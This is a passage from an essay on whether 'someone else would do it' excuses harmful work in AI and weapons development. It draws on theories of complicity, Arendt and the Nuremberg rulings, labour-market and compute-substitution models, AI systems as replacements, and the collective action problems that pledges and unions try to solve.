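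Gardner and Kutz would disagree if she wrote a backup module that the army never switched on. Gardner would say she tried to assist and failed, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. Kutz would call her complicit, like the look-out who never had to shout. She would probably be relieved to learn that the module had never run, and Gardner's account explains her relief better, though Kutz can reply that she deserves no credit for the module never having run.

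The safety researcher is a harder case for both. On Gardner's account, the answer depends on what the researcher's work does. He has assisted if his tests let the company release a dangerous model a month sooner, but not if the company files his warnings unread. If he has assisted, he can cite keeping out a careless candidate only if that was why he took the job. He might ask himself whether he would still want the job if the next candidate were just as careful. If he would, keeping out a careless candidate isn't his reason.

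But the people the model endangers have no reason to care why a researcher took the job. One who took it for the salary and makes the model safer helps them as much as one who took it for their sake and does the same work. Gardner explains when a person can justify his own conduct, but not which choice leaves other people better off.

For Kutz, whether the researcher is complicit depends on what he has joined. He may think of himself as part of a plan to make models safe, while his manager counts the same work as part of the plan to release the next one. The job itself doesn't determine which description is correct. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* proposes instead that a person can be complicit because his professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. This might apply to a researcher whose job is to approve models for release, whatever he privately intends.

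Kutz's main example is also about employees: US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture and abuse did not protect large groups of detainees. Kutz thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused. He still holds them complicit, because they encouraged the policy and gave it legal cover. A safety assessment can give cover too, if a company cites it to defend a release that the assessor thinks is reckless.

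One important difference is that the government intended many of the interrogations, whereas a company that trains a dangerous model doesn't intend a disaster. The researcher's case is closer to another part of Kutz's example, the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, which Kutz treats as a foreseeable but unintended effect of the policy. Kutz says American law could hold the lawyers liable for that abuse only if it accepted recklessness in place of intention. He sees strong arguments against this change, but thinks that if it is ever right, it is right where the risks are very large and the people involved know about them.

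### Degrees of complicity

Gardner and Kutz mostly ask whether someone is complicit, while Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, also ask how complicit she is. On their account, a complicit person must at least voluntarily and knowingly contribute to someone else's wrongdoing, but she doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose. Her blameworthiness depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much that act contributed or might have contributed, and how far she shares that purpose.

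According to the summary in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and what she knew about her contribution and its wrongness. The size of a contribution depends on, among other things, how central it was, how close it was to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether she helped plan the wrong. Replaceability is part of centrality, because a contribution that someone else would have made is less essential.

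The engineer doesn't want civilians to die, but on this account that can't clear her, because she took the job freely and believes the system will kill them. She scores lower on one part of one factor because other applicants would take the job. If she designs how the system ranks targets, her work is also more central than that of a colleague who maintains the login page, even if the company could replace either of them within a week. Cholbi counts keeping the Mafia's books among the unethical jobs. Plenty of accountants could presumably do it, and none of them would need to hurt anyone, but a large criminal business can hardly run without accounts.

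Some factors make the safety researcher more complicit and others make him less so. The possible harm is enormous but uncertain. He suspects but isn't sure that the company is behaving wrongly, and he wants to prevent the harm. He is more deeply involved if he helps decide when the company trains its next model than if he tests the model afterwards. So he may become less complicit by choosing a different job in the same company, which would be impossible if complicity were all or nothing.

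The engineer's unused backup module would count for something on Lepora and Goodin's account, since it might have contributed. This puts them closer to Kutz about the module, though they agree with Gardner that contribution is what matters. Their list doesn't fix how much weight each item should get, so an engineer who wants the job can give a lot of weight to being replaceable and little to being central.

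The scale doesn't cover people who do a wrong together. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of the book, defines complicity as contributing to somebody else's wrong. It treats people who cooperate in a wrong as principals, each fully responsible for the outcome. On this definition, the engineer is an accomplice if the wrong lies in how the army uses the system, but she and her team are principals if building it is already wrong. The same distinction would separate the people who train a dangerous model from a safety researcher who only tests it.

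### Officials who stayed and the defendants at Nuremberg

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964, republished in 2023), the political theorist Hannah Arendt writes that defendants in the trials after the Second World War all used the replaceability argument, saying that if they had not done what they did, somebody else could and would have. She thinks this was true as a description of the system, because a bureaucracy works only if it can replace any of its members, and in Nazi Germany only Hitler was irreplaceable. But a court tries a person, not a system. The judges at the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, refused to treat him as a cog in a machine. Arendt writes that when a defendant says he was only a cog, the court asks why he became one or continued to be one.

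The judges at Nuremberg dealt at length with a related defence, that the accused had followed orders. One trial concerned the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that murdered civilians in eastern Europe. Otto Ohlendorf, who led one of them, admitted the killings. Famous Trials' *Otto Ohlendorf* records that he pleaded superior orders and claimed that Germany had been forced to attack Russia in self-defence. The judges held that people are responsible for choosing to follow an order that is illegal under international law. Facing History's *Obeying Orders* describes two exceptions, for someone who could prove that he did not know the order was illegal, and for someone who obeyed to escape physical harm, torture or death. The judges thought it impossible that members of the Einsatzgruppen had not known their orders were illegal.

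Both exceptions concern what the defendant knew and the danger he faced. Neither covers a man who was safe and well informed but expected a successor to do the shooting. The judges also required steady opposition. In the transcript that Harvard Law School publishes, they say it is not enough for a man to rebel in his mind when he receives the order. Someone who had taken part in the persecution from its early stages also could not claim to be surprised when it ended in murder.

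Like the hitman case, these rulings count against the view that only the difference a person makes matters morally. They don't show that this difference is irrelevant, because a criminal court has to decide whether the accused committed the crime, and it can convict him without deciding whether his refusal would have saved anyone.

Arendt's more original argument is against the official who says that he stayed in his post to prevent something worse. She writes that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She adds that the regime exploited this reasoning. It introduced its measures against the Jews one at a time, and people accepted each one, reasoning that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She also doubts the officials who made this argument, since most were civil servants whose expertise the government needed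 in order to function, not conspirators against Hitler. She would ask them why they supported the regime, not why they obeyed it, because in her view an adult who obeys is giving support.

Arendt concedes that staying might have made political sense if officials had tried to overthrow Hitler early on. *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021) tests her argument on two lawyers who stayed and could both claim to have reduced the evil. Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis and died as a member of the resistance. Bernhard Lösener, a committed Nazi, was a legal adviser on Jewish matters and later said he had secretly fought the persecution from that post. Moltke's life is a serious objection to any rule that decent people must always leave. But a man who was useful to the regime could easily give the same account of himself, as Lösener did.

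Arendt also uses powerlessness in the opposite way from the defendants. People accused those who withdrew from public life of irresponsibly keeping their own hands clean. She answers that taking responsibility for a political situation requires some power over it, so complete powerlessness is a valid excuse for withdrawing. By that reasoning, if the engineer really can't affect what the company builds, nobody can blame her for failing to improve it from inside.

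These cases are far graver than most AI work. The defendants at Nuremberg took part in mass murder, while people still disagree about whether many AI projects do any harm, and a worker can be honestly mistaken about her own project. Arendt says that most of her argument applies to totalitarian states, where anyone with a public role was implicated in the crimes. An engineer in a democracy can find other work, vote, and campaign against the project. Compared with someone in a totalitarian state, she has less excuse for staying in a job she thinks harmful, but a better chance of achieving something if she stays to object.

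Arendt's warning about small steps applies to harmful AI work. An engineer might agree to write logistics software, then surveillance software, then a targeting system, telling herself each time that a less scrupulous person would otherwise do it. Each decision could look reasonable, though she would have refused the targeting job if the company had offered it first. Arendt's question about why a person stayed also applies, because it doesn't depend on how bad the work is.

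### Clean hands at the victims' expense

Glover's complaint about people who keep their hands clean while others suffer is also a powerful reply to theories of complicity. Suppose the engineer would add a check that halves the system's mistakes, and the next candidate would not. If she refuses the job to avoid complicity, two hundred civilians die by mistake instead of one hundred.

In Gardner's version of Jim's choice, kidnappers tell someone to fly a plane into a skyscraper, or they will have fifty planes flown into fifty other skyscrapers. People who think everyone should care equally about preventing wrongs, no matter who commits them, say it is squeamish to worry more about one's own. Gardner is inclined to agree. He adds only that a person is usually better placed to prevent her own wrongs than other people's, so it often makes sense for her to focus on her own first.

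The reply defeats the claim that complicity is never permissible, but none of the three accounts has to make that claim. Lepora and Goodin's formula measures what they call pro tanto blameworthiness, which is how much counts against an act before one considers what counts in its favor. Gardner allows an accomplice to justify herself by the wrongs she prevented, if preventing them was her reason for acting. Kutz's theory concerns what people have to answer for, and he notes that they can answer in many ways, from shame to a resolution to do better. So the engineer could be right to take the job and still share responsibility for the hundred deaths that her version causes.

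The reply also depends on the extra hundred lives. If the next candidate would build exactly the same system, the engineer's refusal leaves the victims no worse off, and nobody can accuse her of protecting her conscience by letting them suffer more. Even a slight objection to being complicit then counts in favour of refusing, unless she badly needs the salary. In many cases between these two, a worker might do a little less harm than her replacement. Gardner says that the amount of wrongdoing on each side matters, but he doesn't say how much less she would have to do.

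## Labour-market models: how much work disappears when one person refuses

A worker needs to know how likely the employer is to find a replacement before she can compare the harm they would each do. So far that likelihood has been a guess, like the older chemist's assurance that George's rival would get the post. Economists can do a little better by modelling the labour market. Employers who lose a candidate offer more pay to attract another, but higher pay also makes some posts too expensive to fill. How much work disappears depends on the relative size of these two effects.

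### One refusal in a competitive market

Suppose many competing companies together employ 10,000 engineers to build targeting software, at $200,000 a year each. One engineer who would have done the work at that salary refuses. The companies still want 10,000 engineers, but only 9,999 are willing, so pay rises slightly. The rise attracts some people who preferred other work, and companies drop some posts that are no longer worth the money. Pay stops rising when the newcomers and the dropped posts make up for the missing engineer.

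Let *S*, the elasticity of supply, be the percentage by which the number of willing engineers increases when pay rises by one per cent. Let *D*, the elasticity of demand, be the percentage by which the number of posts decreases. If there are *N* posts and pay rises by a fraction *x*, then *S* × *x* × *N* people join and companies drop *D* × *x* × *N* posts. Together these have to equal one engineer:

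(*D* + *S*) × *x* × *N* = 1

Companies therefore cut *D*/(*D* + *S*) of a job, and a replacement fills the remaining *S*/(*D* + *S*). If the engineer accepts instead, she adds *D*/(*D* + *S*) of a job. Kuhn uses the same ratio for a different quantity, the share of the gains from an extra applicant that goes to applicants rather than firms.

With *D* = 1 and *S* = 3, a refusal removes 0.25 of a post, and a replacement fills the other 0.75. Pay rises by one part in 40,000, or $5 a year.

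80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that the result is an average over many possible situations. No company will notice $5, and none can cancel a quarter of a post. Most firms don't adjust their hiring until costs have changed enough to justify it. But earlier changes may have brought some firm close to that point, and one more refusal could then make it drop a whole post. If 1,000 refusals would remove 250 posts, each refusal removes 0.25 on average, even if 999 of them have no effect. The engineer can use this average if she doesn't know how close any firm is to changing its plans. If she knows that her employer has already approved the budget for the post, she should use that information instead.

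If all 10,000 engineers get the $5 rise, one person's refusal raises the companies' wage bill by about $50,000 a year. Most of the work still gets done, and the extra money goes to the engineers who were willing to do it.

A replacement may also do less work than the person who refused. If replacements do 0.8 as much, the 0.75 of a post they fill yields 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of a job's work. In that case someone else does 60% of the work, and the refusal removes the other 40%. This is the earlier formula for added harm, *h* − *p* × *r*, with *h* = 1, *p* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.8.

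### What the elasticities might be

If the supply of workers and employers' demand for them respond equally to pay, one person's refusal removes half a job. It removes less when workers move easily between fields, and more when employers readily add or cut jobs as pay changes.

Nobody has measured both elasticities for most occupations. 80,000 Hours mentions two studies of how strongly the supply of nurses to a single hospital responds to pay. One put the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at about 0.1. If *D* = 1, a refusal would remove between 0.21 and 0.43 of a job on the first study's figures and 0.91 on the second's. In a comment under Kuhn's essay, Todd wrote that one extra worker usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, he guessed 0.5 on average, and the interviewer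 replied that this sounded "suspiciously convenient".

80,000 Hours' economic analysis tentatively estimates how many jobs one person adds to an industry by joining it. In banking or consultancy, the figure is probably less than half a job, because people there have transferable skills and leave for other fields when pay falls. In charities, it may be between half a job and a whole one, because people who badly want charity work stay even if it pays slightly less.

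The engineer who turns down a targeting project will probably take another software job, so she doesn't reduce the number of software engineers, and the relevant market is the narrower one for targeting work. Engineers can enter it from the rest of the software industry, which makes *S* large. 80,000 Hours also expects demand to be fairly inelastic in industries that depend on specialised knowledge, because firms can't easily substitute anything else for their staff. Both points suggest that her refusal removes well under half a job. But if many engineers object to weapons work, a small pay rise will attract few of them, and *S* will be lower than the number of qualified people suggests. Estimating how much employers have to pay to overcome such objections requires hiring data.

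The safety researcher's position is closer to the charity worker's. If many of his competitors care more about the work than the salary, his arrival drives few of them out, and he adds more than half a job of safety work. But this holds only if the company would hire more safety researchers when their salaries fell slightly, which a company that has decided on a safety team of thirty would not do.

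The amount of harm prevented by removing a job also varies. Todd gives the example of medicine, where about 100,000 doctors in the UK already treat the patients in most need, so one more doctor achieves much less than the average doctor. Similarly, a large weapons company that loses a quarter of a post will probably give up its least useful work. The loss may be greater in a small start-up, because each of the first few employees allows the others to specialise. An employer can also ask its existing staff to work longer hours, so some of the work continues after the post disappears.

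### Employers who hire differently

In some occupations the number of posts doesn't respond to pay. Todd's example is barristers in the UK, whose number is fixed and whose pay and conditions attract far more candidates than places. Here *D* is zero, so someone who refuses a place removes no posts. The same would be true of a military contract that specifies a team of twenty engineers, or of any company that pays more than it needs to and turns qualified people away. Anyone who refuses is then certain to be replaced, though possibly by someone weaker.

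A limit on the number of workers may apply at only one stage of a career. 80,000 Hours says that someone who turns down a place at a British medical school doesn't change the number of doctors, because another student takes the place, but that a qualified doctor who leaves medicine does have an effect, which it puts at about half a job. Security clearances might work similarly. If the government can process only so many applicants a year, a graduate who doesn't apply frees a place for someone else, but an engineer who resigns after being cleared leaves the employer without a cleared worker it can quickly replace.

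A single employer may also dominate a field, as an army's main software supplier might. It has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, so it hires fewer people than competing companies would. 80,000 Hours says that each person's choice then has a slightly larger effect on employment, but this seems to be a mistake, at least when supply and demand are straight lines. If the lines are equally steep, one refusal removes half a job in a competitive market but only a third of a job at a dominant employer. Leaving a post empty lets the dominant employer pay the rest of its staff a little less, so it needs to cut fewer posts to offset the higher cost of labour.

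Kuhn described employers at the other extreme, who hire everyone above a skill bar. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he says was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. For these employers, *D* is so large that *D*/(*D* + *S*) is close to one, so a refusal removes nearly a whole job.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment under Kuhn's essay. He argued that a trading firm wants to hire anyone who will make it money, and that how much a new trader makes depends on how crowded the whole field is. When people leave trading, those who remain make more, so hiring someone slightly less able becomes profitable. Firms then lower their bar, and people who were just below it replace some of those who refused. Christiano expected the final effect to be much closer to the ordinary supply-and-demand result than to the loss of a whole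 job.

He is probably right about the long run, but the hiring bar may take years to adjust. Todd describes a start-up that has 50 employees and could eventually use 1,000. Until it reaches that size, it may hire everyone who is good enough, and most people don't stay in a job much longer than that growth takes. Frontier AI companies have been growing at a similar pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that these companies' staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

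Fast growth alone doesn't make anyone irreplaceable, though. Todd says that these start-ups are often limited by their managers' time. If managers can train only ten new people a month and more than ten good applicants are waiting, another applicant will take the place of one who refuses. A refusal removes a whole job only if the employer is short of good applicants. The worker can try to find out by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggested in 2015, but an employer who wants to recruit someone reluctant has a reason to say that it would hire the next person.

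### Why the next candidate is usually worse

Employers generally make their first offer to the person they expect to do the job best, so the offer is evidence that a replacement would do less. To see how much less, Robert Wiblin simulated hiring rounds in a spreadsheet for 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). He drew applicants at random from two distributions of ability and compared the best with the second best.

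In one version, ability followed a normal distribution, like height, with most people near the average and nobody many times better than anyone else. The gap between the top two candidates shrank as more people applied, and levelled off at around 0.3 standard deviations. In the other version, ability followed a log-normal distribution, like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest. The gap then grew as more people applied, because a larger pool was more likely to include somebody exceptional. Wiblin concluded that in fields where ability is distributed this way, strong competition for a job can make the top candidate less replaceable.

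This is true of the absolute gap, but the runner-up's output as a proportion of the top candidate's rises slowly as the pool grows. In a log-normal pool like Wiblin's with 100 applicants, the runner-up does on average about three quarters as much as the top candidate, so the 0.8 in the worked example is plausible for a job where ability varies widely. A larger pool still increases the harm that the top candidate adds by accepting, because that candidate is more productive and even a slightly smaller share of their work is a larger amount.

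Wiblin was unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Some evidence suggests that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, and he suspected wider variation mainly in the most creative work, such as academic research. People who would be terrible at a job rarely apply for it, which narrows the gap between applicants. Employers also misjudge candidates, and when Wiblin added these errors to his simulation, the differences became smaller, because the top-ranked candidate is sometimes just the luckiest.

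He also considered an employer hiring ten people at once. With a log-normal distribution, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. An engineer who only just got the offer can therefore say that the next person is nearly as good, but the best of the ten can't. If she refuses, the employer keeps the other nine and adds the eleventh, who may be far less able.

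The table shows how much work one refusal removes under different ways of hiring, if a replacement does 80% as much work as the person who refused.

| How employers hire | Posts removed | Work removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of posts | 0 | 0.2 |
| Competitive market, *D* = 1 and *S* = 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Competitive market, *D* = *S* | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Everyone above a skill bar | 1 | 1 |

Even if the engineer is certain to be replaced, a fifth of the work disappears because she is better at the job than her replacement.

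### Where the replacement comes from

Whoever takes the refused job usually leaves another one, which starts a displacement chain. Todd argues in his thesis that one has to add up the consequences at every step of the chain.

Suppose the engineer refuses a job at one weapons company, and the runner-up, who does 0.8 times as much work as she would, leaves a second weapons company to take it. The second company replaces him with a developer from a games studio who does 0.64 times as much work as the engineer would. If she had accepted, the two companies would have had 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 units of work. Now they have 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. Her refusal has removed 0.36 units, although comparing her only with the runner-up would give 0.2. The runner-up does the same amount of weapons work either way, so the loss is the difference between the engineer's work and the games developer's.

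If the second company leaves its post empty, the chain ends there and the loss rises to a whole unit. If the runner-up came from a hospital's software team, the hospital loses a good engineer, which is a downside of refusing. The engineer who refused also starts another chain when she takes a different job, and the person she displaces there might end up building weapons.

The chain gives the safety researcher a better reason to accept the job than the single comparison does. In the interview, Todd points out that a runner-up who cares about the same problem will probably work on it elsewhere. So a researcher who is completely replaceable at the company may still add one person's safety work to the world. But this assumes the runner-up has another useful post to go to. The same reasoning also applies to refusing, since the researcher could take that other post and leave the company job to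 the runner-up.

In 2013 Christiano tried to work out where this reasoning leads through a sequence of analyses, each meant to be less naive than the last. Todd called it the best attempt he knew. The first analysis counts only what a worker does directly in the job. The second assumes that someone else would do the same work, so it counts only what she would do differently, such as donating her salary or sabotaging the project. The next takes supply and demand into account, and finds that she slightly increases the amount of work done. But in most industries workers move easily in response to pay, so the increase is small, and her salary again seems to matter most.

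Displacement chains undermine this conclusion. After a few steps nobody can tell who has ended up in which job, so Christiano looked at the economy as a whole. Whatever job the engineer takes, the economy has the same workers with the same skills, and if wages draw people to where they are most productive, much the same work will get done. On this analysis it makes no difference which job she chooses. That is a much stronger claim than "someone else will do it", because it covers every job, good or bad.

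It also depends on everyone else choosing jobs for the pay, and Christiano's last step drops this assumption. If all workers cared only about money, they would do whatever work produced the most economic value, and if they all cared only about doing good, they would do whatever work they thought did the most good. Real workers care about both. An engineer who would build targeting software only for an extra $100,000 a year is in effect bidding against the army for her own time. Her moral choice slightly changes what the workforce as a whole will do for pay, and therefore what work gets done.

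This seems the most accurate way to describe a single refusal. The engineer doesn't have to trace the chain, or pretend that she alone keeps a weapon from being built. But Christiano's view doesn't settle the size of the shift, which depends on the elasticities and will be small if most engineers would do the work for a few dollars more. It could be much larger if many of them refused together, which raises coordination problems. Christiano was also tentative about the later steps and hoped that economists would examine them.

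Todd became less confident over time. In his thesis, he argued that tracing a job's consequences through the chain of replacements is usually enough to show which career is ethically better. By 2020, he was describing the calculation mainly to show how complicated it is, though he still denied that replaceability automatically excuses a harmful job in finance.

### When computing power is the limit

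Frontier AI companies need both researchers and compute, the computing power to train models and run experiments. If a company has more ideas than it has the compute to test, having one fewer researcher may not slow it down much. The effect depends on how well researchers and compute can substitute for each other.

The elasticity of substitution between compute and workers, written σ, is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per worker when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above one, workers and compute are substitutes, and researchers might make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If σ is below one, workers and compute are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

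Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. To find out, they estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the baseline model σ is 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

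The other model accounts for the growth of the companies' best AI models, which means that a realistic experiment now takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the latest AI models each company could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

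A rough calculation shows what this disagreement means for a refusal. Suppose a company can't get more chips this year and values each extra piece of research equally. Its elasticity of demand for researchers, *D*, is then σ divided by compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, so take compute's share as two thirds, and keep *S* = 3. If σ is 2.58, *D* is 3.87 and a refusal removes 0.56 of a job. If σ is zero, a refusal removes nothing because, as with the barristers, headcount is fixed. The company needs a certain number of researchers to use its chips, so it will pay whatever it takes to fill an empty post and has no use for anyone extra.

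We can't tell from the data which figure is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the experiments model, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

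The high estimate is also less stable than they suggest. They write that compute and researchers were substitutes in every check of the baseline model. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89, and a value just below one makes the two mild complements. In the rough calculation, that would reduce the effect of a refusal to about 0.31 of a job. They both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

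Other industries offer only weak guidance. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and instead cited a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, a refusal would remove about a quarter of a job, but there is no strong reason to think AI research resembles manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could estimate the figure for AI research by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

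If the company can buy more chips and σ is high, it may respond to a refusal by leaving the post empty and spending the salary on compute. A whole job could then disappear while most of the research goes ahead. A researcher who refuses in order to slow the company down should therefore look at how much research is lost, because the number of jobs lost can be misleading.

### When an AI system is the replacement

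The next candidate may also be an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so overall productivity rises by less. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, a model from the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

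While people still direct the work, these tools increase the amount of research lost when one person refuses. The runner-up gets the same tools, so the fraction of the work that disappears may stay at 0.4. But if each researcher now does what 2.8 used to do, losing 0.4 of one researcher's work means losing what about 1.1 researchers did before.

Once an AI system can do the refuser's entire job, the company can replace her for the price of running it. In the formula, *S* becomes very large and the effect of refusing falls towards zero, as long as the company can get more compute. If it can't, the AI system has to use chips that would otherwise have run experiments. The displacement chain then ends with a cancelled experiment, and the refusal slows the company a little. Companies are already making this trade-off. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to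 run AI models for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Between these stages, AI systems can do some of a researcher's tasks and not others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only humans can do. As AI improves, the share that needs humans shrinks. In a model like this, refusing a task that AI can handle changes little, but refusing one that still needs a human can hold up everything that depends on it. That makes an engineer who writes routine targeting code much easier to replace than one who decides how to test whether the system works.

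It is hard to predict which tasks will still need people. Cunningham and colleagues mention research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, as a possible bottleneck. But in one study they cite, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another study found weaknesses in both taste and execution. In companies' own tests earlier in 2026, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. An engineer who is hard to replace when she signs her contract may be easy to replace a year later, so her original estimate of how replaceable she is may no longer hold when she decides whether to stay.

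## The collective action problem when every worker expects to be replaced

Labour market estimates describe what happens when one person refuses a job and everyone else decides as before. If a company has a fixed number of posts and plenty of applicants, one refusal hardly reduces the work that gets done. This is true for every applicant, so they may all accept for the same reason, and the company gets its team even if every one of them would have liked the project to fail. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which the members of a group would all prefer the result of acting together but each has little reason to act alone.

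### A job that needs ten people

Suppose the company needs ten engineers to build the targeting system, and only fifty qualified engineers are willing to do it. Each of the fifty can truthfully say that her refusal would change nothing, because 49 willing engineers would remain. But if any 41 of them refused, only nine would remain and the project would stop.

A single engineer stops the project by refusing only if exactly nine of the other 99 are willing. She is then pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides whether the project goes ahead. With fewer than nine it fails whatever she does, and with ten or more it goes ahead without her. If each of the others is willing with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that she is pivotal is

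C(99, 9) × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁰

where C(99, 9), about 1.7 trillion, is the number of ways to choose nine people from 99.

| Chance that each other engineer is willing | Chance that one engineer is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 in 10¹⁸ |
| 0.3 | about 4 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 600 |
| 0.1 | about 0.13 |
| 0.05 | about 0.03 |
| 0.01 | about 7 in 10 million |

At 0.1, the company can expect about ten willing people, which is just enough. There is a 54% chance that it can fill the team without her, a 13% chance that it can fill the team only if she joins, and a 33% chance that it can't fill the team even with her. The replaceability argument is therefore almost exactly right when willing people are plentiful, but it can be badly wrong when the company is struggling to recruit. If a recruiter keeps coming back to a reluctant engineer with better offers, that is some evidence that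 the company is struggling.

### When a small chance justifies refusing

The expected impact of refusing is the chance of being pivotal multiplied by the harm the project would do. Suppose the system would kill 1,000 civilians. Refusing saves about 130 lives on average if *p* is 0.1, and between one and two if *p* is 0.2. If *p* is 0.5, the chance of being pivotal is so small that refusing would save far less than one life on average, even if the project would kill everyone on Earth.

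If only expected impact matters, the engineer should refuse when this figure is greater than what would be lost if she refused, including her salary and any good she would do in the job. If she would give up the job to save one life for certain, she should also give it up for a one in 1,000 chance of saving 1,000. In this example, that means she should refuse if *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.2. The calculation must count only the harm that stopping the project would prevent. If the army would then buy another company's system that killed 900 people, only 100 lives depend on her choice.

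The formula also assumes that she knows *p*, which she usually doesn't. If she has no idea how the others feel, so that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, then any number of willing colleagues from 0 to 99 is equally likely too. The chance that exactly nine are willing is therefore one in 100, and refusing saves ten lives on average. Entering 0.5 for *p* instead would be a mistake, because it implies near certainty that between 30 and 70 of the others are willing.

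Few engineers are that ignorant, though. Someone who is confident that at least 40% of the pool is willing again has a negligible chance of being pivotal, and about half of the graduating students whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed had no concern about military work. The hope of being pivotal therefore probably can't justify a lone refusal to work on ordinary military software. The chance is better in a small specialty where many people object.

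### Two games that look the same

Whether the engineers could refuse together depends on how much they want the project to stop. In a simple case, there are two engineers, and either could do the job alone. The job is worth 4 to whoever gets it. If both apply, each has an even chance of getting it, which is worth 2. An engineer who refuses while the other applies gets nothing. If both refuse, the project stops, which each values at 3.

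Each engineer now does better by applying, whatever the other does. If the other refuses, applying gives her 4 instead of 3, and if the other applies, it gives her 2 instead of 0. So both apply and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse than if they had all cooperated.

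If each instead values stopping the project at 5, an engineer who expects the other to refuse will also refuse, because 5 is more than 4. If she expects the other to apply, she still applies. This is an assurance game, in which each player cooperates if she is confident enough that the others will.

| Her choice | Other engineer refuses | Other engineer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 | 0 |
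| Refuse (assurance game) | 5 | 0 |
| Apply (either game) | 4 | 2 |

With these numbers, she should refuse in the assurance game if she thinks the other worker is more than two-thirds likely to refuse. If each thinks the other is less likely than that to refuse, both may take a job that neither wanted anyone to do.

In both games the engineers can end up on the project, each saying "if I don't do it, she will". A worker can tell which game she is in by asking whether she would turn the job down if she knew that everyone else would. If she would still take it, her colleagues' willingness isn't her real reason. If she would turn it down, her decision depends on a belief about other people, which may be wrong, as the surveyed students' guesses about their peers may have been.

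### What pledges, conditional signatures and unions can change

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to refuse works only if breaking it carries a penalty, because otherwise each signer still gains by breaking it. Suppose an engineer who signs and then applies loses esteem among her colleagues worth 1.5 to her. Applying while the other refuses now gives her 2.5, less than the 3 she gets if both refuse, so the penalty turns the dilemma into an assurance game. If the penalty is above 2, refusing is best for her whatever the other does.

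In an assurance game, signers will keep a pledge without a penalty for breaking it if they believe the others will keep it too. Signing by name makes that easier to believe. An anonymous signature adds to the count, but the signer risks less, so it gives colleagues weaker evidence of what she will do.

A conditional signature takes effect only when enough other people have signed, so nobody risks refusing alone. This removes the main obstacle in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it makes people more willing to sign but doesn't stop them from applying afterwards. The threshold also has to be high enough to leave the employer with fewer people than it needs. In the example with 100 engineers, that would take 91 signatures. Even 80 would leave the company with twice as many people as it needs.

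A union can do more, because it can change the consequences of refusing and of complying. It can support members who lose pay by refusing, bargain for a right to refuse certain projects, and penalise members who do work the others have refused. It can also call everyone out on the same day, so that nobody has to go first. But it organises the people who already work there, and the replacement may be an outsider who has promised nothing. It is strongest when the employer would have to replace a whole team at once, with nobody left to explain the old team's work.

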